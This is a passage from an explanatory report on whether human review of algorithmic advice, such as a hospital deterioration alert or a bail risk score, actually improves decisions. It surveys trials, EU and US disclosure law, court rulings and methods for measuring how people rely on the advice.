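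This is a reason not to read too much into the pattern in the pooled experiments. The judge did better than the assessment in at least one important respect, yet combining the two produced no measurable gain. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that their data are interim and their results illustrate their method rather than settle the question.

A larger trial in Utah had a different result. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. Judges who didn't see the assessment demanded cash bail against its recommendation to release in 52.7 per cent of all their cases, compared with 46.1 per cent for judges who did. Seeing the assessment therefore made judges more lenient, but they still rejected about seven in ten of its recommendations to release.

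Whether that change was an improvement depends on how much harm one thinks bail does. Imai and colleagues found that the case for showing judges the assessment generally grew stronger the more weight they gave to that harm. Like the ward alert, a risk score doesn't predict the effect of acting on it, so a judge who corrected every faulty risk estimate could still demand bail where it had no useful effect. To estimate what bail does, Imai and colleagues assumed that they had all the information the judges used, which is more plausible here than usual because they obtained the same files.

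Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on decision aids for judges and concluded that the aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges who depart from the advice can also introduce their own errors. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research in which judges were especially likely to reject recommended alternatives to prison for Black defendants. Black defendants' jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white defendants. Giving a person the final word protects defendants only if that person's departures from the advice are fairer or more accurate than the advice.

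### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised that people must keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that research gives little reason to expect any of these three approaches to prevent harm. An agency can satisfy the first by having someone sign every decision. The other two assume that people will know when to override the software, but most of the studies he reviews found that people often override it wrongly.

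Some official guidance treats a reviewer who almost always agrees with the software as evidence that the decision is really automated. The concern is reasonable, but how often a reviewer disagrees is a bad measure of oversight. A doctor who rejected 30 per cent of alerts at random would look independent while doing more harm than one who followed every alert.

Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make it easier to adopt bad systems. An agency can advertise software as more accurate than its staff and, when critics point to errors, reply that staff check the results. The Wisconsin Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2016, when it allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score, but Green points out that a score can't improve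 sentences if it never changes them.

He also thinks these rules direct blame at the wrong people. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigation, though he had himself said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have checked further, but they hadn't chosen to use a system with that record.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a system before adopting it. The agency would first have to show that the decision suits an algorithm, and that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software could make it with little human involvement. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In between, the agency would need evidence from experiments,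 first with laypeople and then with professionals, that people decide better with the software. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's written case, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the system.

For a hospital, this would mean testing the alert together with the doctors who review it, and abandoning the review if it didn't help. That is better than assuming the review works. But if an alert saves lives, patients may die while the hospital collects evidence. Laypeople in an online experiment may also respond very differently from doctors on a night shift. Public approval is better suited to deciding whether police should use facial recognition at all than to judging the error rate of a ward alert. Green says that how to involve the public properly is still an unsolved problem.

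### Can better conditions fix it?

Defenders of oversight can reply that much of this evidence comes from people working in bad conditions. A reviewer with four seconds per case, no training and no authority to disagree will miss errors, but we can't infer much from that about how well a rested expert with enough time could do. Sterz and colleagues list many changes organisations could make, such as reducing time pressure, designing less tedious jobs, separating conflicting roles, showing trainees examples of the system's errors, and letting people form their own view before they see its output. They also cite cases in which operators caught errors. So does Green, who mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare system in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many mistaken scores.

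Green accepts that better design and training could help, but doubts they can solve the problem. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and checking a prediction that is usually better than one's own can be harder than making one. He adds that even perfect error-checking wouldn't justify a system that violates people's rights. For example, if residents object to constant police surveillance, making it more accurate doesn't address their objection.

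The court trials suggest that the authority to reject advice isn't enough on its own. Judges were free to reject the assessment, and in Utah they did so most of the time. In Dane County the judge could also see the facts behind the assessment, but still made no fewer errors. Judges rarely get feedback on their decisions. Like a doctor who treats early, a judge who demands bail never learns what would have happened otherwise, and more time won't reveal it. A hospital can provide some of this information by showing doctors the combined results of past decisions, especially those from a silent run of the alert.

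Review time also costs money and takes doctors away from other patients. If a careful review takes 10 minutes, reviewing all 135 alerts on the first ward takes 22.5 hours. Sterz and colleagues suggest using a tool to select which outputs a person should review. Suppose past cases show that 45 of the alerts rest on a single unusual reading, and that only five of those patients are ill. Treating all 45 has a net benefit of −20, while treating the other 90 has a net benefit of 85. A doctor would need 7.5 hours to review only those 45 carefully. If she caught every error among them, the ward's net benefit would rise from 65 to 105. If she ignored all 45 alerts instead, it would still rise to 85.

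## What do laws require users to understand?

The law increasingly limits a hospital's freedom to decide which alerts a doctor should review and what she should know about them. Duties to inform or explain apply to different parties at different times: to a developer before anyone uses the software, to a hospital when it chooses who will read the advice, and to a company after it has turned a customer down. A hospital can therefore comply with every rule that applies to it and still leave the ward doctor unable to compare the consequences of treating a patient with those of waiting.

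### What the developer must tell the hospital

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, hiring or welfare benefits, or because it is part of a product that an outside body must assess under EU safety law. A commercial ward alert would probably be such a product, because EU rules treat most software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device needing outside assessment.

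Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions for use that cover, among other things:

- the system's intended purpose
- its tested accuracy, the metrics used, and circumstances that could change it
- foreseeable circumstances in which using the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
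- its performance for particular groups of people and the input data it needs, when appropriate
- any features that help to explain an output, where the system has them
- the arrangements for human oversight and maintenance.

Article 13 doesn't specify which measures of accuracy the developer must report, and the choice can change whether doctors treat a patient. Suppose a developer tests the alert on the first imaginary ward and correctly reports that 29.6 per cent of alerts are right. If doctors on the second ward relied on that figure and treated every flagged patient, they would do more harm than good. If the developer instead reported that the alert flags 80 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of well ones, the second hospital could combine these figures with its own base rate and see that its doctors should not treat on an alert alone.

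These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would normally include a ward alert. The European Commission also missed the Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Act separately requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the technical requirements, including those on transparency and oversight.

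American hospitals have had access to similar information since January 2025, but the requirement to provide it ends on 28 December 2026. The requirement came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

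Under a rule called HTI-1, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. These included the tool's developer and funder, intended patients, known risks, training data, and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule's removal. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen, by drilling down or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A record developer also had to provide the model card for another company's tool if it supplied that tool as part of its certified product, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*.

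In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!" A year later, the same office proposed in HTI-5 to abolish the requirement to disclose those attributes. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a law firm's summary, gives two reasons from the proposal: the office saw no demonstrated clinical utility in the disclosures, and removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

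The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, was narrower than the proposal in most respects. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed 14. But according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), it still removed the model card in full, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC did so because developers said most clinical users did not engage with the information. Nonalgorithmic adds that ONC thought the burden discouraged investment, and that it considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the medical device regulator and a federal rule against discrimination.

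Doctors probably rarely opened a model card during a shift. That made the cards a poor bedside tool, but they were mainly useful to hospitals choosing software or checking whether it still performed as promised. Some public comments made this point, and Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Developers also had a reason to say that nobody used the cards, because they bore the cost of producing them. Better evidence would be whether hospitals that read the cards bought better tools or set more suitable alert thresholds, but the cards had existed for less than two years.

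Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. A large hospital group probably has enough bargaining power to get them, while a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's terms. Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would leave them to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

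The change also makes it harder for hospitals to meet a duty under the federal rule against discrimination. Hospitals that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability. They could get much of this information from the model card, which had to disclose a tool's use of specific demographic data.

### What the doctor must be able to understand

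A hospital may have excellent instructions in a filing cabinet while the doctor on the ward has only a message on her phone. Article 14 of the AI Act deals with the people who oversee a high-risk system in use. The developer has to provide the system in such a way that these people can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly
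- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop it.

Article 26 also requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

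The two articles partly meet the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Article 26 would count against a hospital that left the night alerts to an untrained doctor with no authority to start treatment. Article 14 gives the doctor grounds to ask for more information if she can't correctly interpret the words "high risk". But neither article defines how much understanding is enough or requires anyone to test whether she has it.

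The reference to automation bias is unusual, because legislators seldom write a term from psychology into a statute. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly. Developers have to enable awareness of it, while the hospital, which controls the workload and working conditions that contribute to it, has no equally explicit duty. They also doubt that regulators can easily enforce a duty to enable awareness. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, and that both developers and users be accountable for reducing it.

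Their criticism is persuasive because awareness does little to prevent the bias. In the Pakistani trial, flawed AI advice impaired doctors' reasoning even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output. A regulator could more easily check factors that affect the bias, such as how many alerts a doctor receives in an hour or whether she records her own view before seeing the AI's, than check whether she is aware of it.

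American device law also considers whether a doctor can understand the advice, but for a different purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many types of software. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns in repeated measurements.
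- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The FDA's interpretation of these criteria appears in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance is not binding, and developers may choose another way to meet the statute. For the criterion of independent review, the FDA recommends that they provide:

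- the software's intended use, including the professionals and patients it is for
- the medical information it needs as input, how to obtain it, why it is relevant, and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the software, including the general method, the data, and the results of clinical studies, so that a professional can judge whether these apply to her own patients
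- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

A doctor with all this information would notice a temperature of 700 °C, and she might discover that the software had rarely been tried on patients as frail as hers. The FDA also recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first to avoid overload. This is sensible, because people in the apartment-price experiments missed an obvious error when the screen showed more detail. The agency adds that developers may need to test usability in some cases.

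An accurate system can still fail this criterion. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has enough time and training to assess the supporting studies. The FDA still counts it as a device because the doctor can't tell which information from the patient's record it considers, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

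### When there is no time to review

The FDA doesn't accept that a doctor can independently review advice for a critical, time-sensitive decision, because she is unlikely to have enough time. It also reasons that urgency increases automation bias. Faruq and Deoras, two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that the agency has dropped time pressure from its criterion on recommendations but still considers it when assessing independent review.

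Time pressure alone can change a program's legal status. In one pair of examples, software predicts a patient's risk of heart attack or similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if the software predicts future risk in general, but software that uses the same information to predict risk over the next 24 hours is a device that remains under FDA oversight.

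The ward alert would also be a device. The guidance describes software that analyses hourly pulse and blood-oxygen readings, for instance from a patient's electronic record, to identify signs of deterioration and alert a professional. This software fails all four criteria. The hourly readings count as a pattern, and the alert is a specific output for an urgent decision. CHARTWatch runs in Canada, where the FDA has no authority, but a similar commercial product for an American hospital would be a regulated device.

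For urgent decisions, then, American law relies on the regulator's review instead of the doctor's. This is close to the Validation View, and it is a reasonable way to protect a doctor who has minutes to act. How well it works depends on the evidence the regulator demands. Most devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which usually doesn't require a trial of patient outcomes. A sepsis alert could pass such a review without anyone having measured whether acting on it saves lives.

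For less urgent decisions, the exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor who can review the basis of a recommendation will use her own judgement. The bail experiment in Dane County gives some reason to doubt this, because the judge could see the facts behind the risk assessment but made no fewer errors with the assessment than without it.

The two American agencies also leave a gap in oversight. ONC justified removing the model card partly by pointing to the FDA, but the FDA doesn't review software that meets the four criteria. A developer that wants this exemption must still let doctors review the basis of the software's recommendations, so Nonalgorithmic goes slightly too far when it concludes that only the rule against discrimination remains for many tools. But the developer generally decides for itself whether it has met this requirement, and no official checks that decision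 before the software goes on sale.

### What the patient can find out

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This resembles Buijsman's proposal to explain the decision instead of the system.

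The right in Article 86 covers nearly all the uses in Annex III, so a person denied a bank loan because of a credit score could invoke it. A patient on the ward probably couldn't, because Annex III includes emergency triage systems, but an alert for patients already on a ward would normally be high-risk only because it is a medical device, and Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk for that reason. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them has the same limit. The patient would have to rely on national rules about medical consent or on data-protection law.

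The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their view and demand that a human intervene. The conditions are stricter for health data.

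Despite the word "solely", the rule can apply to some systems in which a person makes the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union established this in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German company, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

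The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the customer, and the bank would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

This reasoning comes close to defining delegation by what determines the outcome, regardless of who signs off. If doctors on a ward treated almost every patient who triggered an alert and almost nobody else, a patient might argue that the alert had made the decision. The hospital could reply that its doctors examine each patient and that the ruling concerned contracts. The hospital's records of how often doctors departed from the alert would be relevant, though not conclusive.

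A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) of February 2025, arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract following an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

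The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This counterfactual explanation is much like the one Vaassen thinks the student applying through GOV-1 should get. The company must also describe what it "actually" did, which suggests that the explanation has to be faithful. A second program that produced plausible reasons afterwards might not satisfy this requirement. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

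These rulings could help the customer find a mistake in the data, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else. They would help the ward patient less. She could learn from a counterfactual how the alert works, but not whether she will recover without treatment. She would also get the explanation only if she asked, and usually after the doctor had already treated her or waited.

### What a commander must foresee

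Most of these rules concern information about the system, but the law of war starts from the consequences of an action. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if they can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

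These duties apply whether the information comes from a scout or from software. Suppose an officer is looking for military vehicles on a road with the object-identification software that Wood and Rebera imagine. If one vehicle in 20 is military and the software has the same error rates as the ward alert, about seven in ten flagged vehicles will be civilian. The officer needs some idea of these numbers to judge the expected harm, but she doesn't have to know how the software recognises a vehicle. If she can have a drone film a flagged vehicle first, she will usually have to.

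The law requires reasonable foresight, not perfect foresight. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. A commander can't defend herself by saying that she ignored information she had. It is less clear what she must do if the software's error rates are unknown because nobody tested it in that region. On one reading of the duty to take feasible precautions, she should not rely on the software until someone has tested it, or should treat its output only as a reason to look more closely.

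In its *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ban would be new law, and it wouldn't cover software that only advises a person.

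The ICRC's test concerns a weapon's effects, so opacity alone would not rule a weapon out. An opaque system that could strike only incoming missiles over open sea might have predictable effects. The effects of a system with fully readable rules might still be unpredictable if its user didn't know who would be in the area when it fired. Applied to a hospital, the test would forbid using the alert on a ward where nobody could predict the effect of acting on it. A developer's instructions alone couldn't satisfy such a rule, because the base rate and the available treatments differ between wards.

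### How much of this helps the ward doctor?

The doctor needs five kinds of information to work out the consequences of following an alert. The table compares them with the three main lists of information that developers must or should disclose. It includes the American exemption for comparison, although the ward alert is too urgent to qualify.

| What the doctor needs | EU AI Act, Article 13 | US exemption for software a doctor can review | US model card, until 28 December 2026 |
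|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for cases like this one | Tested accuracy, with results for particular groups when appropriate | Results of clinical studies, including groups with untested or variable results | Validation and performance |
| Base rate on her ward | No | No, but the description of the data lets her compare patients | No, but the card described the intended patients |
| Cost of each kind of error | Known risks, but not their weight for this patient | No | Known risks and limits |
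| What the advice has already counted | Input specifications when appropriate, and explanatory features where they exist | Inputs used, and faulty or missing values for this patient | Use of certain demographic, social and health data |
| Alternatives and their likely results | No | Often a list of options, but not the result of each | No |

All three lists are strongest on accuracy, which a developer can measure once and report to every customer, and weakest on facts that vary between wards and patients. The weakness is partly unavoidable, since a developer can't know how common deterioration is in a hospital it has never visited, or how much a patient dreads intensive care. The law could still require the hospital to supply its own rate of deterioration. Article 26 comes closest to requiring this, because the hospital must monitor the system and check that its input data are suitable, but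 a hospital could do both without counting how many of its patients deteriorate.

None of the lists requires evidence about the effect of treating early. A developer could fill in every item for the radiotherapy model that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe, and the hospital would learn that the model was accurate but not that acting on it led to deaths.

The rules also differ in whether anyone must understand the information. HTI-1 required only that users could access the information, so a developer complied even if nobody opened the card. The American exemption depends on whether the software is meant to enable review. Article 14 similarly requires that the doctor be able to understand the system, and Article 26 goes further by requiring a competent and trained person. The Court of Justice requires an explanation that the customer can understand. Only the law of war requires the person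 deciding to form a judgement about the consequences, although negligence law may require something similar of doctors.

Requiring users to actually understand the system would not necessarily be better. If the law forbade the night doctor to act on an alert until she understood it, some patients would deteriorate while she read. It makes more sense to require the hospital, which has months to prepare, to understand the system and use that understanding to give the doctor brief guidance, such as "on this ward, three in ten of these alerts are right". The legal test could then be whether doctors act correctly on that guidance.

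Finding out requires records of what people did with the advice. Nonalgorithmic describes such records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained them through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and review by clinicians raised the total to 84 per cent, so the reviewers reversed about 58 per cent of the cases that the AI had not approved. These figures show that review changed many results, but not how often the reviewers were right. Similarly, the AI Act requires hospitals to keep logs of the system's operation, but the logs need not show why a doctor followed or rejected an alert, or what happened to the patient afterwards.

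## Can foresight be written as a requirement and tested?

Most legal duties require only disclosure, so nobody has to check what a doctor can do with the information she receives. A foresight requirement would need a test that she could fail. Researchers in aviation, robotics and software design have developed tests and specifications that come close, but most cover what a person knows about her surroundings or the software. They rarely measure what she expects to happen if she follows the software's advice and if she doesn't.

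### Stopping the scene and asking questions

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around you) into three levels. A person first perceives the relevant facts, then understands what they mean, and finally projects "their status in the near future". For example, a doctor might notice that a patient is taking 26 breaths a minute, realise that he may have an infection, and expect him to need intensive care by morning.

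Endsley's test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator factual questions. She can't look anything up, so her answers show what she had noticed and what she expected. *Shared Situational Awareness within the Hospital Emergency Context*, a review, found that SAGAT was the most common technique in the hospital studies it covered. For example, *Measuring situation awareness and team effectiveness in pediatric acute care* (Coolen, Draaisma and Loeffen, 2019) used it with 24 teams in simulated emergencies on a children's ward.

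Alfuraydi and Al-Moteri (2025), in *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)*, tried the test during real work. They interrupted 40 triage nurses in two Saudi emergency departments for about 30 seconds each, when it was safe to pause, and asked questions such as what the patient's current blood pressure was. Half of the nurses were right about the patient's readings, 62.5 per cent understood what the information meant, and 67.5 per cent correctly projected what would come next, but only four nurses got everything right.

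More nurses succeeded at projection than at perception, which is odd because each level is supposed to build on the one below. The marking may be one reason. Each pause included only one question about the future, and the researchers checked the answer with the patient's physician instead of waiting to see what happened. If the nurse and the physician shared a mistaken expectation, the nurse would still pass.

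A hospital could test an AI system's predictions by comparing them with later outcomes. But a doctor choosing between treating a patient and waiting needs two predictions, one for each choice, and the usual question, "What will happen to this patient?", has only one answer.

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) adapts the test to people who work alongside a machine, and changes the third level to predicting the machine's future behaviour. This makes sense if what happens next depends largely on what the machine does. But a doctor on the ward could correctly predict that the alert will stay silent for the next 48 hours without being able to predict whether the patient will survive.

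### Specifying what the screen must show

In a 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues turned Endsley's levels into a specification for the displays of robots and other automated agents. According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), the third level covers expected outcomes, the possibility of success or failure, and any ambiguity in the predictions. The right-hand column below applies the model to the ward alert.

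| Level | What the display must show | What the doctor's phone might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current goal, state and plans | "Estimates risk of deterioration. Last update 02:00, from readings taken at 01:40" |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the limits it takes into account | "Fast breathing and white-cell count raised the score. No recent blood-oxygen result" |
| 3 | Its projection of outcomes, with the uncertainty | "If you wait, about 30 in 100 such patients will deteriorate. If you treat now, about 7" |

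The third level is the nearest existing attempt to specify foresight. Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that people in their simulations consistently performed better as agents became more transparent, and considered the transparent agents more trustworthy. However, the researchers were testing their own model. Their agents also had an advantage over the ward alert, which has no plan of its own to project. A robot can project the outcome of a plan it will carry out itself, such as when it will arrive.

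A display can also meet the specification even if its projection is wrong or nobody reads it. A designer can therefore use the model to decide what to put on the screen, but the hospital still has to test whether the projections are right and whether doctors use them well.

### Predicting the software

In a simulatability test, a researcher shows a person some cases with the software's outputs, then asks her to predict its outputs for new cases. A high score shows that she has learned how the software behaves. This is useful on a hospital ward because an alert that surprises her is a reason to check for a faulty reading or a result she has missed.

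But someone can predict a system's output without foreseeing the consequences of acting on it. On the second imaginary ward, a doctor with a perfect score could name in advance all 107 patients the alert would flag. Only eight of them are ill, so treating them all would still do more harm than good. Someone who didn't know how the alert works but knew how rarely it was right on that ward would make a better decision. Similarly, in the apartment-price experiments, the people who were best at guessing a model's predictions were no better at following it.

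Much of the research on explanation also focuses on the system's outputs. *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021) reviews 222 papers and collects the questions that researchers assume users will ask. Several are about hypothetical situations, including "What would the system do if I did Y?", but the answer to that is another output. A few concern wider effects, such as how algorithms will change people's working practices. Hardly any of the examples are about how the person affected would fare under each option.

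### What users ask for

When researchers ask users directly, consequences come up more often. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five computer-science teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined using software that recommends drug doses, and the teachers software that places students in courses. Each looked at a mock-up of the screen and explained what they would want to know and what they would do with that information.

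The resulting catalogue has 12 categories of information in four groups:

- how the model works for this case: the variables it used, and how different inputs would change the result
- how its makers built it: its technical specification, their assumptions about users, and the source of the data
- the user's surroundings: trusted outside references, the qualifications of the people involved, other users' experiences, and who else is taking part in the decision
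- accountability: how to get help, the consequences for the user, and the consequences for others.

Participants most often mentioned outside references, such as clinical guidelines. One doctor wanted the price of each drug next to the recommendation, to judge whether a patient could afford to keep taking it. Another wanted to know what other doctors were doing, to avoid making a decision that worked against theirs. A teacher who learned that the software was 95 per cent accurate asked what happened to the other 5 per cent. None of these questions is about the inner workings of a model, and the legal disclosure lists cover few of them.

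The catalogue is a good source of questions for a hospital designing a display. It doesn't show whether the answers improve decisions, because participants only described what they would do. Mansi and colleagues also count changes of mind as actions, and these outnumbered the rest by 2,190 to 470. They include one doctor's remark about trusting the application more, but on the second ward more trust would lead to more harm. People may also not ask for what they most need. For instance, the catalogue has no separate category for the base rate on their own ward.

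### Monitors for unequal treatment

Software can also check other software that is in use. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) imagine a university that scores applicants for its doctoral programme from their grades, a test result and the ranking of their last university. Unica, the employee who oversees the scoring, rejects everyone below a threshold unless she finds a problem with the score. Checking every applicant by hand would be slow and unreliable, so a monitor looks for signs of unfairness and reports them to her.

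The monitor applies a rule about similar cases. If P is the scoring program and i and i′ are two applicants, the rule says that

difference between P(i) and P(i′) ≤ f(difference between i and i′),

where f sets how far apart two scores may be for a given difference between the applicants. Suppose the university allows a gap of at most 2 points between applicants whose grade averages differ by 0.1 and who are otherwise the same. If raising one applicant's average by 0.1 adds 15 points, the monitor alerts Unica. A hospital could similarly look for patients with nearly identical readings but very different risks.

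Someone has to decide which differences matter, and that is partly a moral choice. In medicine a small change in one blood result sometimes justifies a large change in risk, so a strict rule would raise false alarms. Even a justified warning doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong. The rule also doesn't test accuracy. A useless alert that gave every patient on the first ward a 5 per cent risk would satisfy it, because similar patients would be treated identically.

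### Does the advice improve decisions?

A more direct approach is to measure what people do with the software's advice. The usual method compares a person's answers before and after she sees the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four kinds by whether the person or the software was right at first and whether she then changed her answer. If they agreed from the start, the researcher can't tell whether she relied on the software. Simpler measures count how often the final answer matches the advice, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these confuse reliance with agreement.

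*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring reliance by the value of the results instead of by counting right and wrong answers. The measure distinguishes between people who follow advice too often or too rarely and people who follow it at a sensible rate but on the wrong occasions.

Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts, of which 30 are right. Without the alerts, she would have waited in every case. With B = 4 and H = 1, treating all 100 patients scores 30 × 4 − 70 × 1 = 50. Forty of the alerts rest on a single unusual reading, which the doctor can see in the chart, and only two of those 40 patients are ill. The best rule available to her is to treat only the other 60 patients, of whom 28 are ill, which scores 28 × 4 − 32 × 1 = 80.

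If she scores 60, she has gained 10 of the 30 points, or a third, available beyond following every alert. The table shows two ways a doctor could get that score.

| | Doctor who treats 80 patients | Doctor who treats 60 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients treated | 28 | 24 |
| Well patients treated | 52 | 36 |
| Score | 60 | 60 |
| Best possible score for that number of treatments | 65 | 80 |
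| Share of the 30 points lost by following too often | 15/30 (50%) | 0 |
| Share lost by following the wrong alerts | 5/30 (17%) | 20/30 (67%) |

Guo and colleagues call these shares reliance loss and discrimination loss. The first doctor mainly needs to treat less often, so it might be enough to tell her how many alerts are wrong and at what risk treatment becomes worthwhile. The second already treats the right number of patients but needs help recognising the weak alerts. A hospital could not tell from the score of 60 alone which problem it had.

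The gain is measured from the score for following every alert or the score for the doctor's unaided decisions, whichever is higher. Here the starting point is 50, the score for following every alert, because without the alerts she would wait in every case and score zero. If her unaided decisions had scored 55, she would have gained only 5 of a possible 25 points, or a fifth.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three existing experiments. In the law-test experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people followed the software somewhat too often, as the researchers had suspected, but this reduced their performance only a little. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions reduced it far more. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the software was so much better than the people that even an ideal user would have gained hardly anything from human judgement. In the third, on predicting rearrest,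 people who made their own forecast first followed the software at a rate closer to the right one, but were slightly worse at telling when to follow it.

The best possible score is hard to estimate when every case is different. The main calculation treats each observed outcome as the only one that could have happened, so the ideal user seems to know the future and real users look worse. A more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions. The method also assumes that the only choice is between the person's answer and the software's, so it would have to change for a doctor who could order a test instead.

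### A requirement for the ward alert

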